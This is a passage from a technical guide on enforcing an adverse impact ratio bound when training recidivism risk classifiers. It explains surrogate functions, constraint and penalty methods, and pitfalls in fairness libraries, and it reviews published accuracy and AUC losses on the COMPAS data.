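| Employee leaves | Marital status | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In four of the five, two thresholds bought a much better ratio for the same accuracy. On the subscription data both methods reached parity.

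The table probably overstates the loss from hiding the group from the classifier. On the credit data, the group-blind method produced worse accuracy and a worse ratio than using no constraint, which the best possible group-blind classifier could not do. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the method, which approximates the constraint and does not guarantee accuracy. The gap in each row therefore combines the loss from hiding the group with the loss from an imperfect training procedure, and the comparison cannot separate them. None of the five datasets concerns crime. For a recidivism tool, the loss from hiding the group depends on how well a defendant's age and criminal record predict race, while a better training method could reduce the other loss.

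## Building the bound into training

Lipton and colleagues put part of the accuracy lost in their tests down to the training method, which only approximated the constraint. Every method approximates somewhere, because the adverse impact ratio counts yes-or-no labels and most training algorithms need quantities that change smoothly as the model changes. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write the bound as inequalities on the two groups' rates.
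2. Replace the yes-or-no label in those inequalities with a surrogate, a smooth function of the score.
3. Choose between a hard constraint, which the finished model has to satisfy, and a penalty, which adds a charge for disparity to the training loss.
4. Train the model.
5. Recompute the ratio from the labels that the finished model assigns.

The last step is still needed when the software reports that the constraint holds, because that report usually refers to the surrogate, and the real ratio can be much lower.

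### Two inequalities and a surrogate

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, write the bound as a pair of inequalities. In the notation used so far, with q_B and q_W for the shares of Black and white defendants labelled low risk, they are

q_B − τ·q_W ≥ 0 and q_W − τ·q_B ≥ 0.

The left inequality is the linear form of the bound from the previous section. The right inequality keeps the ratio at or below 1/τ (1.25 when τ is 0.80). A developer who doesn't object to a higher ratio can leave out the right one.

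The linear form also helps when the algorithm trains on small random batches. If every batch has a fixed number of people from each group, the batch values of q_B − τ·q_W average out to the value on the whole dataset, which is generally not true of the ratio itself.

The rates still depend on labels. Let t be the distance from a person's score to the threshold, positive on the low-risk side. The label is a step function of t: 1 (low risk) above zero and 0 below. Training proceeds by small changes to the model's parameters, and a small change usually moves nobody across the threshold. The rates then stay exactly the same, so the algorithm has no indication of which direction would raise the ratio. A surrogate φ(t) changes a little whenever t does, and its average over a group stands in for the group's rate. Some surrogates resemble the label much more closely than others:

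| Function | t = −0.20 | t = −0.05 | t = 0.05 | t = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear: t itself | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^−t) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Ramp: t + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Sigmoid with t multiplied by 50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Ramp with t multiplied by 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

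### Constraining a covariance

The linear surrogate is the crudest and the easiest to train with. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, used it in the group-blind method that Lipton and colleagues later tested. They require

−c ≤ (1/N) · Σ (z_i − z̄) · t_i ≤ c,

where z_i is 1 if person i belongs to one group and 0 if to the other, z̄ is the average of z, and c is a limit that the developer sets. The middle term is the covariance between group membership and distance from the threshold. For a linear model such as logistic regression, t is a linear function of the parameters, so the problem is convex: it has no false minima, and standard solvers find the best solution. Race appears only in z, which the finished model does not need.

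Khatti and colleagues show that the covariance equals the gap between the two groups' average t, multiplied by the product of the groups' shares of the data (about 0.24 in Broward County). The method therefore equalises average distances from the threshold, but the ratio depends on how many people are on each side of it. Suppose ten white defendants all have t = 1, while five Black defendants have t = 5 and another five have t = −3. Both averages are 1, so the covariance is zero, but all the white defendants and only half the Black defendants are low risk, which makes the ratio 0.5.

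Conversely, moving the five Black defendants from t = 5 to t = 9 changes the covariance without changing any labels. Zafar and colleagues write that a model with equal rates will have a covariance near zero given enough data, but this holds only if the two groups' scores have similarly shaped distributions.

The paper notes that no formula converts c into a ratio, and that the relation depends on the model and the dataset. The developer therefore has to train at a series of values of c and measure the ratio each time. On the paper's two datasets, which cover income and a bank's marketing campaign, smaller values of c gave higher ratios, and a covariance of zero corresponded to a ratio of about 1.

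The same paper reverses the problem for an organisation that has already decided how much performance it will give up. The algorithm minimises the covariance while keeping the training loss within a chosen percentage of the unconstrained model's. A stricter version limits the loss for particular individuals, so that nobody in the better-off group loses a favourable label. In Zafar and colleagues' test on the bank data, the ordinary method closed the gap only by taking favourable labels away from the better-off group, much like the repair in Broward County that flags more white defendants and helps no Black ones. The stricter version avoided this but was less accurate for the same ratio.

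### Reweighting the training data

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) keeps the labels unchanged and reweights the training examples. The method works with any constraint that is linear in the groups' rates, so it covers the bound on the ratio, although the paper's worked example is demographic parity.

Take the error rate and add λ·(τ·q_W − q_B), where λ is a price on falling short of the bound. Each low-risk label for a Black defendant now earns a discount of λ divided by the Black share of the data, and each one for a white defendant incurs a surcharge of τλ divided by the white share. With λ = 0.05, τ = 0.80 and the Broward shares of 60 and 40 per cent, the discount is 0.083 and the surcharge 0.100:

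| Defendant | Cost of "low risk" | Cost of "high risk" | Label to learn | Weight in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, no new arrest | −0.083 | 1 | Low | 1.083 |
| Black, new arrest | 0.917 | 0 | High | 0.917 |
| White, no new arrest | 0.100 | 1 | Low | 0.900 |
| White, new arrest | 1.100 | 0 | High | 1.100 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can now train the model, with no built-in handling of race or fairness. If the model may use race, these weights move the ideal thresholds to 0.54 for Black and 0.45 for white defendants, which satisfy the previous section's equation linking the two thresholds. If the model may not use race, the weights produce the kind of adjustment Menon and Williamson derived, in which the threshold rises with the probability that a person is Black. Once λ passes 0.60, the discount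 exceeds 1 and the algorithm trains the model to label even Black recidivists low risk.

Agarwal and colleagues find λ by setting up a game between two players. One trains the best model for the current λ. The other raises λ when that model violates the constraint and lowers it when there is room to spare. They repeat this until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The final classifier consists of the models from all the rounds and uses one of them at random each time it labels somebody.

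Drawing a model at random makes it possible to meet the bound exactly even when no single model does. If one model has q_B − 0.80·q_W = −0.02 and another has +0.03, using the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent meets the bound exactly. But randomness is a serious drawback for a court, since the same defendant could get different labels on two runs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer an alternative for cases with few constraints, which is to train one model at each point on a grid of penalty weights and keep the one with the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. In their tests, the grid sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, but its results on new data were very close to those of the randomised classifier. For a bound on one ratio between two groups, a grid over a single penalty weight seems more sensible.

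Agarwal and colleagues prove that the randomised classifier comes close to the lowest possible error, assuming that the learning algorithm minimises the weighted number of errors. Logistic regression, one of the two algorithms in their experiments, minimises a smooth loss instead, so using it reintroduces a surrogate for the error count. The guarantee also allows some violation of the bound, which shrinks as the developer raises the maximum penalty weight. A maximum of 100 adds about one percentage point to the allowed violation.

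### The ratio option in Fairlearn

Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, a chapter in the user guide of an open-source fairness library, describes both versions of this method. It has an option called ratio_bound, which a developer could easily take for τ. It means something different. With a ratio_bound of r, the library requires

r ≤ (a group's rate) / (the overall rate) ≤ 1/r

for each group. It compares each group with everybody, including the group itself, and not with the other group. The guide does point out that the ratio between two groups is bounded only indirectly.

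In Broward County the difference is large. Black defendants make up 60 per cent of the data, so the overall rate is 0.60·q_B + 0.40·q_W. Setting r to 0.80 allows the white rate to reach 1.25 times the overall rate, at which point q_B/q_W is about 0.67. A developer who set r to 0.80 to satisfy the four-fifths rule could therefore fall well short of it. To guarantee that q_B/q_W is at least 0.80 with these group shares, r has to be about 0.88, and the required r changes with the shares.

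A smaller trap is that the constraint applies to the rate of label 1, which recidivism files usually use for a new arrest. Unless the developer recodes the data so that 1 means low risk, the library constrains the ratio of high-risk rates, which can behave quite differently from the ratio of low-risk rates. Another is the slack of 0.01 in the guide's example, which loosens the bound further. The current version of Fairlearn still offers both settings, with a default slack of zero.

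### Setting the price from the real labels

Neural networks take too long to retrain from scratch for every penalty weight on the constraint, so developers usually update the model and the penalty weight together. After each step, the penalty weight rises in proportion to the shortfall τ·q_W − q_B, and falls, though never below zero, when q_B exceeds τ·q_W. This is a Lagrangian method, named after the function that adds the weighted constraint to the loss.

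If the algorithm measures the shortfall with a surrogate, the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint stops rising once the surrogate meets the bound, even if the classifier's actual labels do not. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2019). They use the surrogate, which they call a proxy constraint, only to update the model, because that step needs a gradient. Updating the multiplier needs no gradient, so for that step they use the rates of the actual labels. Suppose the classifier labels 65 per cent of white and 45 per cent of Black defendants low risk. At τ = 0.80, the shortfall is 0.80 × 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.07, so the multiplier keeps rising even if the surrogate shows no shortfall.

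The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on constraint violations, can also overshoot. When it is high, the model overcorrects, the multiplier then falls, and the disparity returns. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, saw such cycles when they trained on the COMPAS data under a related constraint, which limits how much predictions change when someone alters a person's recorded race or gender. The quality of the final model then depends on where in the cycle training stops. Drawing at random from the models saved during training fixed this, but it requires storing and running many models. An augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, damped the cycles, and the last model was about as good as the random mixture. The damping should also work for a bound on the adverse impact ratio, though Boero and colleagues did not test one.

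### A hard constraint on a smoothed step

Khatti and colleagues make the surrogate so close to the real label that the difference hardly matters. They start from the ramp in the table above and round off its two corners by replacing each max(t, 0) in its formula with ½·(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small number that controls the rounding. They call the result a smoothed step. Multiplying t by a scaling factor makes it steeper.

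Scaling strongly affects the sigmoid's estimate of the ratio. If the model's output is a probability and the threshold is 0.5, t can only lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so an unscaled sigmoid stays between 0.38 and 0.62. For example, a model might give every white defendant a 0.70 chance of avoiding a new arrest and every Black defendant a 0.45 chance. It would label all the white defendants low risk and none of the Black defendants, so the ratio would be 0. The unscaled sigmoid estimates the ratio at 0.89, while a sigmoid with a scaling factor of 50 estimates it at 0.08.

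By their theorem, if every person's φ(t) is within γ of 0 or 1 and the groups' surrogate rates differ by at most ε, the real rates differ by at most ε + γ. A similar argument works for the ratio, because each group's surrogate rate is within γ of its real rate. If the surrogate meets the bound, q_B − τ·q_W is at least −γ(1 + τ). When 65 per cent of white defendants are low risk and τ is 0.80, a γ of 0.01 guarantees a real ratio of at least 0.77, but a γ of 0.05 guarantees only 0.66. One person very near the threshold is enough to make γ large, so the guarantee will often be weak for recidivism scores, and measuring the ratio afterwards is easier and more informative.

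Khatti and colleagues train the model with sequential quadratic programming. At each step, the algorithm approximates the loss by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, solves this simpler problem exactly, and uses the solution to update the parameters. The developer specifies τ and has no penalty weight to tune.

They tested the method on two standard datasets, neither of which concerns recidivism. The Law School data record whether 20,798 law students passed the bar exam, with race as the protected characteristic. The Adult data record whether 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected characteristic. The results below are for the training data.

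With unscaled surrogates, the smoothed step almost achieved the requested ratio, while the sigmoid fell far short of it. With a scaling factor of 50, both came very close. The smoothed step's advantage therefore mostly disappears once a developer scales the sigmoid properly. Scaling did not make the training problem harder to solve, even though a steep function is nearly flat for most people and so gives the algorithm little information about how to adjust the model.

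| Data | Ratio in the recorded outcomes | Accuracy if everyone gets the commoner label | Accuracy at τ = 0.80 | Accuracy at τ = 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law School | 0.78 | 89.1% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Adult | 0.36 | 75.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% |

Khatti and colleagues report that the constraint began to bind at a τ of about 0.78 on the Law School data and 0.36 on Adult, and they link these values to the ratios in the recorded outcomes. The recorded ratio is a useful first guess at where a bound will start to bind, but a model's ratio can differ from it. In Broward County, the ratio is 0.80 in the recorded outcomes and 0.63 in COMPAS's labels, so a bound of 0.70 would bind on COMPAS even though the recorded outcomes satisfy it. Training an unconstrained model and computing its ratio gives a better estimate.

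The Law School accuracy at 0.80 is weak evidence that the bound has little effect on accuracy. The trained model cleared the bound by about 0.013 on the scale of q_B − τ·q_W, so the constraint was probably not restricting it at all. At 0.90 the constraint did bind, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 of a percentage point. But the model had been only one percentage point more accurate than predicting that everyone would become a lawyer, so the bound removed about a fifth of that advantage.

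The loss of accuracy is clearer on Adult. The same network reached 84.6 per cent under a different fairness constraint, which suggests that the bound of 0.80 lowered accuracy by at least three points. Each training run on Adult took about six hours and twenty minutes on a laptop with the smoothed step, compared with two and a half hours with the covariance constraint. On the smaller Law School data, both took around 11 minutes. Training on a recidivism file the size of Broward County's should take closer to 11 minutes, at least with a simple model.

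### Constraint or penalty

A penalty is the easiest way to add fairness to existing training code. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) provides a library of them. One family divides each group's rate by the overall rate and penalizes the ratio's distance from 1. Because of the division, the model can't reduce the penalty by shrinking every group's rate by the same proportion. The library computes rates from predicted probabilities, and Buyl and colleagues note that these only approximate the rates of yes-or-no labels. The two would match, on average, only if a court assigned labels at random with those probabilities.

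The weight on the penalty is difficult to choose. In a convex problem like Zafar and colleagues', each hard constraint corresponds to some weight, and both give the same model. With a neural network this correspondence can fail, and some ratios may not be achievable with any weight. When Khatti and colleagues penalised the squared gap between the groups' rates, a heavier penalty on the Law School data sometimes gave a larger disparity than a lighter one.

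Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, publish the full results of one such search. They predicted income in Oklahoma and wanted the average loss for white and non-white people to differ by no more than 0.005. These are the results on validation data:

| Penalty weight | Loss | Violation of the constraint |
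| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

An untrained network had a loss of about 0.7. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 increased the loss very little but left much of the violation in place. By a weight of 4, the violation was nearly gone, but the network was little better than an untrained one.

The penalty was less awkward in a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status. Loss and violation changed steadily with the weight, and the tuned penalty did about as well as the constrained methods, although finding the weight took a preliminary search. A developer bounding the adverse impact ratio knows the required value in advance, so a hard constraint avoids most of that search.

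### How reliable the algorithms are

Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the algorithms for training neural networks under constraints when both the loss and the constraints are estimated from random batches. They found none that is guaranteed to converge in the general case. Boero and colleagues prove convergence for the augmented Lagrangian, but they assume smooth functions and a nearly perfect solution to each intermediate training problem, which nobody can verify for a real network.

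The benchmark therefore compared four algorithms in practice, on the Oklahoma data. The switching subgradient method checks the constraint on a batch at every step, and works on the constraint if the violation is too large and on the loss otherwise. Stochastic Ghost solves a small quadratic problem on batches of random size. The other two are augmented Lagrangian methods, one of which (SSL-ALM) has an extra term that discourages sudden changes in the parameters. The gap below is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, computed from the published averages over ten runs on the training data:

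| Method | Accuracy | Gap between the groups' rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 81.4% | 19 points |
| Penalty | 81.0% | 18 points |
| Switching subgradient | 80.9% | 19 points |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 79.0% | 17 points |
| SSL-ALM | 79.2% | 15 points |
| Stochastic Ghost | 77.0% | 16 points |

The augmented Lagrangian methods offered the best compromise, and Stochastic Ghost varied a lot from run to run. The switching method satisfied its constraint best but did poorly at reducing the loss, and it left the gap between the groups' rates unchanged. The benchmark constrained the groups' losses, not their rates, so the unchanged gap isn't really a failure of the algorithm. A developer who needs a certain adverse impact ratio has to constrain that ratio directly, because another fairness constraint may not produce it.

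Constraining the difference between rates does not guarantee the bound on the ratio either. In *humancompatible.train*, a software toolkit by the same team, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) keep each group's rate within five percentage points of the overall rate. For two groups of equal size, that allows a ratio as low as 0.82 when the overall rate is 50 per cent and 0.33 when it is 10 per cent. Yeh and colleagues warned about this problem with differences. The toolkit's algorithms accept other constraints, so a developer can supply the two inequalities on the ratio instead.

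### Signs that training has failed

Four failures are common enough to check for every time:

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The surrogate meets the bound but the labels miss it | The ratio computed from labels is well below the surrogate ratio | Scale the surrogate, or request a higher τ |
| The penalty weight has no predictable effect | Neighbouring weights give ratios that jump or move the wrong way | Use a hard constraint |
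| Batches contain too few people from one group | The constraint value swings from batch to batch, or cannot be computed | Fix the number from each group, or use all the data at every step |
| The model gives nearly everyone the same label | Accuracy is close to the share of the commoner outcome | Look at the overall share of low-risk labels, and loosen the bound or drop other constraints |

If a group makes up 2 per cent of the data, a random batch of 64 people has no member of that group about 27 per cent of the time, which leaves the group's low-risk rate undefined. The toolkit from Kliachkin and colleagues draws equal numbers from every group for this reason. But even with 32 people from each group and low-risk rates around one half, chance alone moves q_B − 0.80·q_W by about 0.11 from one batch to the next, while a model with a ratio of 0.78 misses the bound by only about 0.01 on that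 scale. Recidivism datasets often have only a few thousand people, so a developer can usually avoid the problem by computing the rates on the whole training set at every step, as Khatti and colleagues did in their main experiments.

A model that gives everyone the same label is harder to catch, because it passes the fairness test. It passes even if it labels everyone high risk. Both rates are then zero and the ratio is undefined, but the inequalities still hold, since 0 − τ·0 ≥ 0. Khatti and colleagues' results appear to include such a model. When they imposed the bound of 0.80 on the Adult dataset together with a second constraint, which they call equal impact, the model satisfied both almost exactly and was 75.7 per cent accurate. Predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 is 75.6 per cent accurate. The model's accuracies for men (69.3 per cent) and women (88.8 per cent) are also within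 0.2 points of what that prediction would give. The model had learned almost nothing about who earns more, although Khatti and colleagues present the result as evidence that their method can enforce several constraints at once.

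## How much AUC and accuracy fell in recidivism experiments

A developer can measure how much a bound reduces performance by training the same model at a series of bounds and plotting its performance against the adverse impact ratio it reaches. In related experiments on the Broward County data, most of the losses were small, at about one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 to 0.02 of AUC. But these experiments constrained something other than the adverse impact ratio, so a developer has to convert their results before using them to choose τ.

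### Tracing the curve

1. Divide the people at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train a model without a bound and compute its ratio.
3. Choose values of τ between that ratio and 1. For a model that starts at 0.65, steps of 0.05 give seven bounds, from 0.70 to 1.
4. Train again at each bound, with the same features, the same training loss and the same rule for setting the threshold.
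5. On the test set, record the AUC, the accuracy, the ratio the model achieved and the share of each group it labelled high risk.
6. Repeat all of this on new random splits and average the results.

The horizontal axis should show the achieved ratio, because a model trained with τ = 0.80 may have a ratio of 0.77 or 0.84 on new people.

Some settings need to be tuned again for each fairness bound. One is the regularisation strength, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. When Zafar and colleagues constrained support vector machines (a type of linear classifier), they tuned this setting for the unconstrained model and reused it for the constrained ones. They note that retuning it at each level could improve performance. Reusing it favours the unconstrained model, so the measured drop in performance is too large.

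Some of the trained models will be worse than another on both accuracy and fairness, and the developer should drop them. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which traces trade-off curves for classifiers built on language models, uses validation data to decide which settings to drop and test data to plot the rest. Using the test data for both would favour models that happened to do well on those people. The procedure also adds a classifier that gives everyone the same label, which forms one end of the curve. In Broward County, that classifier has an adverse impact ratio of 1 and an accuracy of 53.4 per cent.

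ProPublica's counts are enough to draw a crude curve by hand. Suppose a developer starts from COMPAS's own labels and moves randomly chosen Black defendants from high to low risk until the bound holds:

| Bound (τ) | Black defendants flagged | White defendants flagged | Accuracy | AUC of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ratio 0.63) | 58.8% | 34.8% | 65.1% | 0.651 |
| 0.70 | 54.4% | 34.8% | 64.4% | 0.642 |
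| 0.80 | 47.8% | 34.8% | 63.4% | 0.629 |
| 0.90 | 41.3% | 34.8% | 62.4% | 0.617 |
| 1.00 | 34.8% | 34.8% | 61.3% | 0.604 |

Accuracy falls by about one point for every 0.10 increase in the adverse impact ratio. The decline is linear because each randomly picked person lowers accuracy by the same amount on average at every stage. A method that is allowed to use race can lose less accuracy by picking people near the threshold, so these losses are an upper bound for group-aware methods that start from the same labels, but not necessarily for group-blind methods.

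Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the share of all defendants labelled high risk falls from 49 to 35 per cent, a change the ratio does not show. The tool therefore becomes more lenient as well as more equal. A constraint can also increase the share flagged. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives an example from consumer lending, where a model flagged low-income borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as high-income ones. A parity constraint reduced that ratio to 0.97 by flagging about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level, although the model had previously flagged under 4 per cent and only 20 per cent defaulted.

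### What researchers constrained instead

The ideal experiment would use recidivism data, impose a series of bounds on the adverse impact ratio, and plot AUC for both the training and test sets. The closest experiment predicts income instead. *Data-Driven Minimax Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (2022) trained a linear model to maximise AUC while capping the disparity between men and women at five levels, from 0.20 down to 0.01. The best achievable AUC fell as the cap tightened. Zafar and colleagues plotted accuracy against disparity in favourable labels, but only for income and bank-marketing data.

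Other researchers using recidivism data have constrained the difference between two groups' rates of high-risk labels. Some have constrained the difference between the groups' false-positive rates (the share of non-recidivists labelled high risk) and false-negative rates (the share of recidivists labelled low risk). Others have constrained ranking errors, such as how often a non-recidivist from each group is ranked as higher risk than a recidivist.

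Adverse impact ratios are fairly consistent before any constraint is applied. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.645 by race for a model tested on 1,584 people in the COMPAS data, close to the 0.63 of COMPAS's own labels. A typical model would therefore have to change substantially to meet a bound of 0.80.

### Losses of accuracy

The most recent experiments found small losses but closed only part of the gap. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, considered the case where developers have no record of race. Their method estimates each person's race from age, sex, crime rate and the COMPAS score, then trains a logistic regression with a penalty on the dependence between predictions and estimated race. They used 11,750 COMPAS records and averaged the results over five splits, training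 on 70 per cent of the people and testing on the other 30 per cent.

Accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.678, a drop smaller than the variation between splits. The reported gap between Black and other defendants fell from 0.171 to 0.132, but some of that fall may come from how the gap was measured. For their own method, Lin and Booth report a substitute measure based on estimated groups, and the estimates identified race poorly, with an AUC of 0.62. Sorting people into the wrong groups tends to make the groups look more alike.

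A comparison model that used recorded race avoids this problem. Its accuracy was 0.674, a loss of 0.7 percentage points, and its gap was 0.122. If these gaps are differences between label rates, and 60 per cent of non-Black defendants get the low-risk label, the adverse impact ratio rose from about 0.72 to 0.80.

Lin and Booth's comparison also includes the simple remedy of deleting the features most closely related to race. Accuracy fell to 0.595, and the gap was 0.185, slightly larger than with no remedy. On these data, deleting features reduced accuracy far more than constraining the model did.

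Narla instead left the trained models unchanged and then set a separate threshold for each racial group, using data on 6,172 defendants. None of the three types of model lost more than 0.035 in accuracy, and one became slightly more accurate. Some of the loss would probably have occurred without a fairness constraint, because the unconstrained models used the default threshold while the adjusted ones used thresholds chosen to maximise balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of recidivists and non-recidivists labelled correctly). Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the effect of this difference from that of the constraint.

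The thresholds were supposed to produce equal rates across groups, but gaps remained when they were applied to new people. Among groups with at least 30 test records, the largest gap between any two fell from 0.385 to 0.187 for logistic regression, from 0.361 to 0.200 for gradient boosting and from 0.202 to 0.163 for a random forest. With the smallest groups included, the gap for logistic regression appeared to grow from 0.545 to 0.714. However, the test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so relabelling a single person could change this figure substantially.

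Zafar and colleagues described their 2019 experiment in enough detail to estimate the adverse impact ratio. They used data on 5,287 Black and white defendants, with five features including race, and averaged the results over five 70/30 splits of the data. They constrained error rates with a version of their covariance method and compared it with Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 method, which sets a threshold for each group after training.

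A group's low-risk rate follows from its error rates and base rate. The unconstrained model wrongly flagged 35 per cent of Black non-recidivists and missed 32 per cent of Black recidivists. With the base rate of 51.4 per cent from ProPublica's counts, its low-risk rate for Black defendants was

0.65 × 0.486 + 0.32 × 0.514 = 0.48.

The same calculation gives 0.74 for white defendants, so the ratio was about 0.65. For the constrained models, Zafar and colleagues report accuracy and the gaps in error rates, but not the error rates. The estimates below assume that each model wrongly flags 25 per cent of Black non-recidivists. Assuming 20 or 30 per cent instead changes the estimates by little more than 0.01.

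| Method | Error rate constrained | Accuracy | False-positive gap, Black minus white | False-negative gap, Black minus white | Estimated ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | None | 66.4% | 18 points | −29 points | 0.65 |
| Covariance | False positives | 65.3% | 3 | −10 | 0.86 |
| Covariance | False negatives | 65.6% | −5 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Covariance | Both | 65.4% | −2 | −3 | 0.94 |
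| Group thresholds | False positives | 66.1% | 1 | −8 | 0.88 |
| Group thresholds | False negatives | 65.4% | −6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Group thresholds | Both | 63.2% | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

Every constrained model would have passed the four-fifths rule, and all but one lost about a point of accuracy or less. The model with the smallest loss, 0.3 of a point, reached an adverse impact ratio of about 0.88. Reaching that ratio by moving randomly chosen Black defendants to low risk, starting from the same unconstrained model, would have lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points.

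The most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.80 must be at least as accurate as any other model above that bound, including the one at 0.88. These results therefore suggest that a group-aware classifier with these five features should be able to meet the four-fifths rule while losing about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy or less. That difference is about five people in a test set of 1,586, so the exact figure means little, but a loss of several points would suggest a poor training method. A group-blind classifier could lose more accuracy, because every model in the table was allowed to use race.

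The largest loss, 3.2 points, was in the row where both error rates were equalised with thresholds alone. Each group's predictions are then no better than those for the group that the model predicts less well at that point on the ROC curve. The covariance method left gaps of similar size but lost only 1.0 point, so the choice of method can matter more than the strictness of the constraint.

An experiment with neural networks had a similar result. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) required the model to correctly identify equal shares of Black and white recidivists in the COMPAS data. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unconstrained network.

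### Losses of AUC

The clearest AUC figures come from Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*. They trained small neural networks to rank about 9,400 people in the COMPAS data, keeping a fifth of the people for testing. Without a fairness constraint, the test AUC was 0.72, and Black non-recidivists were 20 percentage points more likely than other non-recidivists to outrank a randomly drawn recidivist.

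A penalty on the difference in average scores reduced it to zero, and the AUC fell to 0.71. Groups with equal averages can still differ among the highest scores, where a court would probably set its threshold, and the model did produce slightly more false positives for Black non-recidivists in the top quarter of scores.

Vogel and colleagues therefore tried a stricter penalty, which aligns the two groups' scores at particular points near the top. At the threshold that flags a quarter of non-Black non-recidivists, the unconstrained score flagged 57 per cent of Black non-recidivists. With the stricter penalty, the two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other, and the AUC was 0.70.

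These losses of 0.01 and 0.02 are about 5 and 9 per cent of the model's improvement over guessing. Because the figures are rounded, a fall from 0.72 to 0.71 could be almost nothing or nearly 0.02. Kallus and Zhou's loss of 0.013, from adjusting Black defendants' scores, is in the same range. Vogel and colleagues tried several penalty weights but published COMPAS results for only one weight per constraint, chosen to give an interesting trade-off, so their results cannot show how the loss grows as the weight increases.

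Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024), in *FROC*, varied the strictness of the fairness constraint. Their method starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots the share of recidivists flagged against the share of non-recidivists flagged at every threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve. At each threshold, the method adds the difference between groups in the share of recidivists flagged to the difference in the share of non-recidivists flagged, and requires the total to stay within a tolerance.

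The method meets the tolerance by making predictions worse for the group with the higher curve, without improving them for anyone in the other group. Suppose that at some threshold the model flags 20 per cent of non-recidivists in both groups, but 60 per cent of recidivists in one group and 45 per cent in the other. With a tolerance of 0.05, the 60 per cent must fall to 50. The method can do this by keeping the model's label for 75 per cent of the better-predicted group, flagging 5 per cent regardless of score and clearing the other 20 per cent.

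Vummintala and colleagues tested this on three types of model, comparing Black defendants with everyone else at 20 tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. The loss of AUC shrank to zero as the tolerance loosened. A 1 per cent drop in accuracy came with a 7 per cent improvement in disparate impact for two of the models and a 3 per cent improvement for the third. After either improvement, a model that started at a ratio near 0.65 would still be well below 0.80.

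The COMPAS code printed in the paper uses the index of the training people to select its "test" people. If the published plots come from that code, they show performance on people the model was trained on, and the losses may be different for new people.

*Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization* (2023) compared no penalty with the strongest penalty it tried, on COMPAS and other datasets, and found that AUC within each group fell only slightly. This result is encouraging but incomplete, because AUC within each group leaves out pairs of people from different groups, whose relative ranking a fairness penalty is most likely to change.

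### Where the cost steepens

The table below lists the main results. All of them use the COMPAS data from Broward County, and none of the experiments bounded the adverse impact ratio. A gap of 0.10 is equivalent across two rows only if both experiments constrained the same quantity.

| Study | People | Method | What it constrains | Disparity before and after | Performance before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
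| Lin and Booth | 11,750 | Penalty, estimated race | Difference in rates | 0.171 to 0.132 (possibly different measures) | Accuracy 0.681 to 0.678 |
| Lin and Booth | 11,750 | Constraint, recorded race | Difference in rates | 0.171 to 0.122 | Accuracy 0.681 to 0.674 |
| Narla | 6,172 | Group thresholds, logistic regression | Difference in rates | 0.385 to 0.187 | Accuracy 0.686, loss of 0.035 or less |
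| Zafar and colleagues | 5,287 | Covariance constraint | Both error rates | False positives 0.18 to −0.02, false negatives −0.29 to −0.03 | Accuracy 0.664 to 0.654 |
| Vogel and colleagues | 9,400 | Penalty | Average ranking errors | 0.20 to 0.00 | AUC 0.72 to 0.71 |
| Vogel and colleagues | 9,400 | Penalty | Score distributions near the top | 0.32 to 0.02 (non-recidivists) | AUC 0.72 to 0.70 |
| Vummintala and colleagues | Not stated | Adjustment after training | Both error rates at every threshold | Tolerances from 0.1 to 0.001 | AUC loss grows from about zero as the tolerance tightens |

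The theory predicts a curve that starts flat and then steepens. Zafar and colleagues' results fit that prediction once the dominated models are gone. Their model at a ratio of 0.86, for instance, was less accurate than the one at 0.98, so nobody would choose it. The remaining models trace this path:

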